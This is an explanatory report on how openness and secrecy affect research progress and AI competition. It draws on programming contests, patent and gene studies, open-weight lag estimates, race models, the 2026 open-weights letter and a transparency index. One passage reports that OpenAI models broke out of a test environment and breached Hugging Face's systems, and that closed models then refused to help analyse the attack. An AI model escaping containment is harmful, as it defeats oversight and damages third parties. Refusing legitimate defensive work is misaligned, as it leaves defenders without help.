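Yin and Wang tested this prediction on 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries. The tasks were optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so participants could keep improving their programs. In the earlier contests everyone could see all entries immediately, but later contests hid them for the first two days. Over matching periods, the open contests produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting entries as the hidden ones. In the later contests, records also came faster once entries became visible.

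The organisers did not choose at random which contests to keep open, so changes in the problems or the participants over the years could explain some of the difference. Comparing the two phases of the same contest avoids this, but participants got two days' worth of hidden entries at once when the open phase began. The burst of records that followed may have been faster than constant openness would sustain.

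The test also counts records without measuring their size. If the best score rises from 80 to 82 in 20 steps in an open contest, and from 80 to 85 in two steps in a hidden one, the open contest has ten times as many records but less progress. For AI, a similar count might show how often someone improves on the best published method, but not how much better the models become.

Yin and Wang also looked at data-science contests in which entries stayed hidden. Record holders kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. In the model, a record holder's chance per attempt falls only as 1/ln n, because they can refine the best entry. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the record holder's chance halves, while everyone else's falls by a factor of 100. Skill probably explains part of the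 gap, since better programmers are more likely to hold records.

Yin and Wang expect the same pattern in AI, where laboratories that keep their best methods secret would continue to improve them while others fall behind. Their data include 10,439 AI algorithms tested on 385 tasks, and new records on these tasks come in the same kind of bursts. But they did not directly compare open and closed AI research.

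### A contest with randomly assigned disclosure

In Yin and Wang's model, openness changes what people try but not how many attempts they make. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) measured both in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, and randomly assigned them to three groups with similar skill ratings. Participants in every group had two weeks to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments in DNA sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School.

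Members of one group saw scores and rankings but not each other's code. Members of a second group could open and reuse any entry as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked with hidden entries for the first week and open ones for the second.

| | Hidden | Hidden, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted at least one entry | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Entries | 319 | 236 | 99 |
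| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group achieved the best score with less than a third as many entries as the hidden group. Its active members also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 on average compared with 14.1, so the whole group spent only about half as much time on the problem. (Only 60% of participants answered the question about hours.)

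Of the 33 people who submitted entries in the open group, 30 looked at other people's code, examining about 34 entries each. Experts classified all the programs by which of ten basic techniques they combined. The open group's entries were concentrated on fewer combinations, and every one used a combination whose best score was above the median. Openness steered people away from weak approaches. It helped the top scorers most, raising the 90th-percentile score from 47 to 94 while leaving the median about the same.

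Openness therefore made each attempt more productive but reduced the number of attempts. Boudreau and Lakhani think this trade-off holds in general, but warn that the open group's better performance may not hold elsewhere. Each condition had only one group, so a single unusually good idea could have had a large effect on the result. The problem also suited sharing, because people could improve a program in small steps. If the best approach had looked poor at first, the hidden group's wider search might have been more likely to find it.

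The open group also had a smaller first prize, $250 a week instead of $500, because half the money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. The group's lower effort may reflect the smaller prize as well as the risk of being copied.

The group that switched halfway most closely resembles a publication embargo like Google DeepMind's. It had nearly as much variety and participation as the hidden group and beat that group's best score by 12 points, but it did not match the open group. It had only one week to use what it learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer open phase would have let it match the open group.

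### Inventions that the US government kept secret

Programming contests last days or weeks, but keeping an invention secret can affect later work for years. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies these longer effects using patent applications from the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could delay a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if it thought disclosure might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled most of those still in force.

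Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents eventually received more citations than others. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy look helpful. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. Most became public at about the same time, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. Gross compared secret patents from each year with ordinary patents from the same year and field. Relative to the ordinary patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940.

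Gross found this effect on citations only for patents whose holders had no government contracts for war research. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, secrecy does much less harm when the people best placed to use an invention still learn about it.

Gross found what looked like a missing generation of later inventions. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded among citing patents filed later still. Inventors eventually built on the long-secret inventions at a normal rate, but there is no sign that they did extra work to make up for the delay.

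Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

These results don't isolate the effect of disclosure, because a secrecy order also withheld the inventor's patent rights and could prevent sales. An AI laboratory that conceals a training method can still sell the resulting model. Small firms that received many secrecy orders often stopped patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The wartime orders were also harder to evade than a laboratory's confidentiality rules, since violations could bring up to two years in prison. New terms from the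 secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, which suggests that few of the secrets leaked.

### Restricted genes and mice

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) examined a case in which people could see information but not use it freely. Around 2000, the private company Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. The public project posted its results within 24 hours. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest.

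Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 genes. Between 2001 and 2009, these averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, companies and medical centres used 3.0% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others. These gaps arose partly because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. After accounting for this, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

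Celera's own genes allow a cleaner comparison, because the public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and their earlier publication records did not predict which would be freed first. Once both groups were free of Celera's restrictions, researchers published about as many new papers a year on one as on the other. But they still knew less about how the genes released in 2003 affected traits and diseases. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restrictions had permanently set research back by a year. For AI, this suggests that a short embargo can leave public knowledge permanently behind, even if research resumes at full speed afterwards.

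Some researchers may have worked on unrestricted genes instead, so science as a whole may have lost less than 20–30% of its output. Celera's entry may also have sped up the sequencing, since the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans. Williams estimated how much harm the restrictions did once Celera had entered, not whether the world would have been better off without the company.

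*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied the opposite change, in which restrictions were removed. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two technologies for engineering mice and limited how academics could use the animals. In agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1990s, it gave academics a free licence and dropped its claims on their later discoveries. A non-profit laboratory then supplied the mice.

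The researchers tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers describing engineered mice. The agreements affected about a tenth of these papers, and citations to them rose relative to the rest after the change. According to Williams, an earlier draft put the increase at 20–40%. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the same mouse before, and the citing papers covered more new topics.

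Openness increased the variety of work among mouse researchers but reduced it among TopCoder programmers. The programmers were all free to take part and were trying to maximise the same score, so seeing a successful program gave them a reason to copy its approach. The mouse researchers were asking different questions, and easier access to the mice allowed more of them to pursue their own. AI laboratories competing on the same benchmarks probably behave more like the programmers. Academics with access to a new method or model may behave more like the mouse researchers, using it for projects that the laboratory that developed it would not have tried.

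Murray and colleagues (2016) found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is weaker evidence about commercial laboratories, because academics gain recognition when others use their mice, while a company may lose customers when a rival uses its method.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

The contests are most relevant to AI research that takes little time and compute to repeat. Another programmer could test a change to a TopCoder entry almost immediately. The closest equivalents in AI are small post-training experiments, such as the *DAPO* team's improvements to R1's method. In such work, publication probably produces the chains of small improvements that Yin and Wang describe.

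Pre-training a frontier model is much slower and more expensive, so each published idea gets fewer tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods show their full benefit only at scale, so small experiments may be a poor substitute.

Having few competitors weakens the effect further. If each competitor that sees a method has a 5% chance of improving it within a month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 82% with 33 competitors but only 19% with four. Publication may still be worthwhile with four, especially if it stops them from repeating one another's failed experiments. But results from a contest with dozens of participants probably overstate how much publication would speed up frontier AI research.

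The record holders' advantage in hidden contests is probably larger than a leading AI laboratory's, because rival laboratories can learn something from the leader's products and former staff. Programmers in those contests couldn't see the best entry. But openness in AI usually reveals less than it did in the contests. An open TopCoder entry included all the code needed to run and change it, while even DeepSeek's V4 report leaves out the training data.

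The studies of patents, genes and mice are more informative about how widely people build on a discovery than about how fast the best result improves. They are fairly good evidence that restrictions reduce follow-on work, because they used three different methods in three different settings and all found a reduction. But their percentages can't be converted into months of AI progress. Researchers who can't use one laboratory's model can often use another's, so a closed laboratory may miss out on improvements to its own methods while the total amount of research hardly changes.

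The TopCoder experiment also suggests a possible drawback of openness. Contestants who could copy one another worked less, and a laboratory might likewise cut its spending if competitors could use its discoveries immediately. The open group lost a quarter of its active participants but still had 33. There are only a few frontier laboratories, so if one cut back, the loss could outweigh the benefit of sharing its results.

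## How disclosure changes competition between laboratories

A laboratory that publishes a method gives up part of its lead, so how much it loses by publishing depends on how long leads are. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

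Epoch combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Epoch leniently counts an open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By the stricter rule, it was already five months behind.

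In the same data, the scores of the leading closed developers' models differ by at most about half of the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1, with margins of error of several points each. Secrecy has not given OpenAI, Google or Anthropic a long lead over the other two, at least in released models.

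The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two narrower measures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models on cyberattack tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, separates public tests from private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
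| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable than the public ones. Epoch also suspects that open-weight developers tune more heavily to public tests than closed developers do.

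Epoch's general estimate ends on 28 May, before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) ranked K3 among the most capable models anywhere. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, along with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. Holding it in memory takes 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone can download K3, but few people outside companies and large laboratories can run it on their own machines.

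All of these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch notes that closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a closed laboratory uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer publishes within days, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of about seven. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it.

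Laboratories also use their models for research, so a strong unreleased model could help its developer pull further ahead. If a leader's research ran 20% faster than its rivals', its lead would grow by about 2.4 months a year, and outsiders would see the difference only when the leader released the results.

### Paying for research that rivals can copy

Economists have long argued that markets spend too little on research that others can easily copy, because an inventor pays the whole cost of a discovery but receives only part of its value. Kenneth Arrow made this case in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

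An experiment might cost $10 million and produce a method worth $6 million to each of four laboratories. The method would be worth $24 million in total, but a laboratory that had to publish it immediately would gain only $6 million and would not run the experiment. If the laboratory could keep the method secret and use it to take $8 million of business from the other three, it would earn $14 million and go ahead. Secrecy would make useful research profitable in this case, although the other three laboratories would have to go without the result or pay to repeat the experiment. But the $8 million is a transfer between companies, so secrecy can also make experiments profitable when they cost more than they are worth to everyone combined.

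If the laboratory in this example also sold chips, as Nvidia does, and wider use of the method brought it $5 million in extra chip sales, it would earn $11 million by publishing, enough to cover the cost. In March 2026 Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to the Chinese business-news article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain this way because they mainly sell access to their models.

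*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out when a developer gains by opening an AI model. The developer chooses a degree of openness from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (weights, code and data all public, with no restrictions). A second company then adapts the model to a particular use, which costs less the more open the model is. As the developer opens the model, it loses direct revenue but gains reputation.

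Suppose direct revenue is worth half of the final model's value to the developer, reputation is worth 30%, and running the model costs 10%. Under the paper's formulas, the developer of a weak model, with a starting performance of 0.1, earns 0.065 if the model is fully open and about 0.04 if it is almost closed, because the second company improves the open version much more. The developer of a strong model, with a starting performance of 1, earns about 0.35 if the model is almost closed and loses money if it is fully open.

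Google and OpenAI give away weaker models and sell access to stronger ones, which fits this result. But part of the result follows directly from Qiu and colleagues' assumption that opening a model costs more the better it performs, partly because a capable open model needs more safety work.

### Races in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) asked how competition affects safety when the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Team i has a capability c_i and chooses a safety level s_i between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c_i − s_i wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s_i. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

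More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so does more information. The table shows the game's solution for two teams that each care only about winning (e = 1) and whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | The winner's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
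| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rival has little reason to reduce safety. Lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to only about 55%, and the added risk of disaster roughly cancels that gain. But a team that knows its lead is 0.3 can't choose a safety level above 0.3, because the other team could then drop all precautions and overtake it. A team that knows it is far ahead can be completely safe, but narrow leads are common enough that the average risk is higher than when teams don't know their positions.

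Most of the increase in this example comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's adds only nine percentage points. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, it adds nothing on average: the risk is 50% when teams know neither capability, 67% when they know only their own, and 67% when they know both. The model is therefore a weak argument against publishing test scores but a stronger one against publishing methods, because a rival that copies a method shrinks the leader's lead and leaves it less room for precautions.

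In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because it lets more people use existing knowledge at almost no extra cost. He was more worried about the long run. If developers share their science and source code until they build very advanced AI, the leader will have only a small lead and may be unable to pause for safety work without being overtaken. But openness also makes it less likely that one developer will control the technology alone, so he did not conclude that secrecy was better overall. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was beneficial in both the short and long run.

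The measured lags give a rough estimate of how long Bostrom's pause could last. A closed laboratory four months ahead of the best open-weight developer could pause for about four months before that developer caught up. But its closed rivals are much closer behind, so a laboratory that paused alone would usually lose its lead sooner, whatever it had published.

### Three laboratories that publish everything

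Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about openness, as long as it is complete. Gan imagines three laboratories racing from a model that can automate the engineering work of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, a constant share that it chooses to making models more capable, and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three businesses. If none happens, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as an ordinary business. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 1.08.

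Safety knowledge grows over time, so delay can make development safer. Gan defines V as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A laboratory keeps slowing down until V falls to a threshold:

racing: V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π, common rule: V = r.

N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ the sensitivity of the prize to a head start (0.075) and π the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5). With three laboratories, the racing threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The first term is three times r because one laboratory's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would. The second term reflects the better chance of winning the prize that a head start gives. Under a common rule, all three laboratories slow down together, so none falls behind and the threshold is only 0.25% a month.

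| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three laboratories that publish all findings at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

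Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so a slow laboratory reaches the later stages with far more chips. Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 0.06% therefore makes development only about four times slower.

Publication has the same effect as the common rule for two reasons. Each finding moves all three laboratories forward together, so extra research can't improve anyone's chance of winning. And because all three work from the same frontier, a laboratory that speeds up raises the hazard everywhere and has to weigh all of it. This applies only to publishing research findings, since a developer that released a model's weights but kept the method secret could still get ahead with its next model.

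The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are model inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to produce that share. He presents these numbers as scenario values rather than estimates, and the 69 months follows from them. If the race took 36 months, the common rule would stretch it to 84.

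The result also depends on laboratories expecting a substantial risk and acting on it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5–10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a general one. Races shorter than about 13 months don't fit the assumed behaviour either.

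Laboratories in Gan's model lose little by slowing down, because their payoff leaves out the revenue they earn from customers along the way. They also can't change speed midway or choose how much to spend on safety. The model has no separate cost of contributing research, so the underfunding problem Arrow described does not arise. If research cost money, full publication would give each laboratory a further reason to leave the research to others.

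Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of his ideal: papers come out late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic laboratories publish. A six-month delay, for example, would multiply the publishing laboratory's odds against each rival by about 1.57 and raise its chance of winning from 33% to 44%. This would restore much of the reason to hurry.

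Partial openness could even make the race faster. If published methods helped a fourth laboratory reach the frontier but all four could still keep their latest improvements secret, the table suggests that the race would take 15 months instead of 18. Gan warns that this result depends on how risk grows with the number of laboratories, and that under another assumption each laboratory might do less research. The benefit he finds comes from making it impossible for any laboratory to get ahead, and no current publication policy comes close to that.

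### Pausing when rivals can hide their progress

Interest in slowing down grew during 2026. Willison reported that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, and in September Amodei advocated giving safety research and institutions time to catch up. Laboratories that agreed to slow down would need a way to know whether the others were doing the same.

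*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's technology advances at full speed. When the better firm's technology is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, a year of racing puts the frontier six months of full-speed progress above it, and the firms would have to pause for a year for the threshold to catch up.

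When the two firms are level, both pause if they are within a certain distance above the threshold and race if they are further past it. One likely reason is that in the model each further step adds no more danger than the one before, while the pause needed to restore safety keeps getting longer. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to come early.

A firm that pauses needs to know whether its rival has paused too. Gan reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first.

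Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals raises the risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps firms hold back. In the first model, each team makes a single choice and can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms act repeatedly, so each can hold back as long as the other does and start racing again if the other cheats. Frontier laboratories release several models a year and watch one another closely, which is more like the repeated game. Near the end of a race, when a final effort might decide the winner, the single-choice model may fit better.

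An unreleased model is a hidden capability of this kind. To make a joint slowdown easier, a laboratory could disclose how capable its internal models are without explaining how it trained them. Rivals would learn that a result is possible, which is useful to them, but far less useful than a technical report like DeepSeek's. OpenAI's chief scientist made a limited disclosure of this sort in November by publishing pre-training measurements, which showed outsiders progress that they couldn't see from released products.

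### Whom withheld weights delay

Secrecy affects some people more than others, whereas the race models treat rivals as equals. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who has to wait if a laboratory withholds the weights of a model that people could use for attack or defence. A well-funded competitor, a state agency or a criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, but ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, often can't.

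If a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, its chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). A release at the start would raise its chance of having access at that point by the same amount. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Without a release, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. A release would therefore increase access at one year by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

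This does not settle whether to release a model. People who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get have few other routes, so a release gives them almost the full 100 points. Nobody can recall the weights after release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best for some values of the inputs. The baseline rates are assumptions, and Commey suggests that anyone reviewing a release estimate them for that model.

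As a compromise, a laboratory can give selected defenders the model first. This helps only if they finish protecting their systems before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and the public release comes after six months, they have about a 52% chance of finishing in time, using Commey's baseline rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Delaying the release to a year raises the chance to only 64%, because adversaries may find a substitute in the meantime.

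OpenAI and Anthropic can build strong models without each other's weights, while a university or a start-up may have to rely on models that others release. Withholding weights probably does more to preserve the gap between large and small developers than to protect one leading laboratory from another.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned the choice into a political dispute. About four days after its launch, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and of requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Chinese commentary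 *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (王, 2026). The administration was not united, since another adviser, David Sacks, had publicly championed open-weight AI.

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. The letter, which does not mention China, argues that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. The signatories accepted that nobody can control or easily trace released weights, but argued that relying on a few closed models also creates risks. They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get compute and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

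Most of the parties had an obvious financial interest. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money can help predict its position, and 吕 lists several of the motives in the table.

| Party | Commercial interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to run any model | Signed at launch |
| Microsoft | Sells cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI | Signed at launch |
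| Meta | Gains if free models undercut rivals' subscriptions | Signed at launch |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups that can't afford to pre-train large models | Signed at launch |
| OpenAI and Google | Sell access to closed models but also release weaker open-weight ones | Signed later |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |

None of the letter's original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which fitted the commercial explanation well. OpenAI and Google then signed, and by 3 August Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". Yet cheap open-weight models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

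Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout and reported accusations that it wanted to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies, but would not stop an authoritarian government from building a powerful model in secret or criminals from downloading one. He instead supported tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his position partly serves the company's commercial interests, but he rejected the measure that would have protected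 it most directly.

The two sides disagreed most about safety. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect for flaws. However, 王 points out that nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code, so outsiders can test an open-weight model but can't simply look inside it. Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. For example, he said a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

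An incident that month supported the letter's argument about cybersecurity. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used an open-weight model it could run itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic named Papadatos replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage with the same model.

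The letter and Amodei's reply are about access to weights, not the publication of training methods. Moonshot released both K3's weights and a detailed report, but a company could support everything in the letter and publish neither. OpenAI and Google were able to sign it without disclosing anything new about how they build GPT or Gemini.

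## What outsiders can learn and check about frontier models

A rival reads a technical report to learn how to build a similar model, but most other readers have different questions. A hospital considering the model needs to know how often it invents facts and what the company does with patients' records. A regulator needs to know whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and who tested that. Neither can learn these things from DeepSeek's learning rates and optimizer constants.

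Some information would help outsiders a great deal and rivals very little. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the company train on my conversations? | Its policy on users' data | Very little |
| Academic | Had the model already seen the test questions? | The overlap between training data and tests | Little |
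| Regulator | Could the model help with a cyberattack? | Test methods and results | Some, because they show what is possible |
| Local government | How much electricity and water did training take? | Energy, water and compute figures | Some, because they show the scale of training |
| Author | Did the company use my book? | A list of data sources | A lot |

Outsiders can answer few of these questions, though they could answer most of them if laboratories withheld only what helps a rival build models.

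### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on their disclosures three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including how people use the model and how the company handles misuse.

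The team invited 23 companies to fill in a report on their flagship model. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others from public documents, with help from a search program built on Anthropic's Claude. Two team members independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their initial scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

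On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives DeepSeek 32.

The companies averaged 27% of the points for disclosing what goes into a model, 46% for the model and its release, and 49% for what happens after release. They have an obvious competitive reason to hide what goes into a model, but they also left out about half of the information on what happens after release, most of which would not help anyone train a better model. For example, none gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, and none reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model.

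Companies explained some of their omissions. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google said that the amount of training compute, combined with the number of weights and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach. It also said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material in it.

IBM's disclosures show how much a company can choose to reveal. It put the cost of its 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model at about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Only one other company, Writer, gave a total cost. Both sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask where a model's data came from because they may take on legal risks when they build it into their own products. Neither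 builds frontier models, so they have less to lose by publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why DeepSeek scored below closed rivals

DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its training method, yet it scored lower than three companies that did neither for their flagship models. The table shows each company's points on the main groups of indicators, calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published. The totals also include some smaller groups.

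| Group (number of indicators) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data (12) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Size and contents of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compute (9) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Architecture and other facts about the model (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Measures to make the model safer (5) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Usage and effects on society (12) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
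| Monitoring after release (7) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguards for people who build on the model (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rules for users and for the model's behaviour (9) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Total (100) | 46 | 41 | 35 | 32 |

DeepSeek earned seven of the 13 points for compute and facts about the model, compared with one each for Anthropic and Google and none for OpenAI. But it earned nothing on the 24 indicators about usage, effects, monitoring and safeguards for developers, while the other three each earned between 10 and 14.

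The index also gives little credit for detailed methods. A full description of a model's architecture earns one point, as does a programme that pays people to report flaws. Three indicators cover training methods, but none requires a company to disclose learning rates, optimizer settings or failed experiments. Although the index is a reasonable measure of what the public can find out about a company, it poorly reflects how much another laboratory can learn from it.

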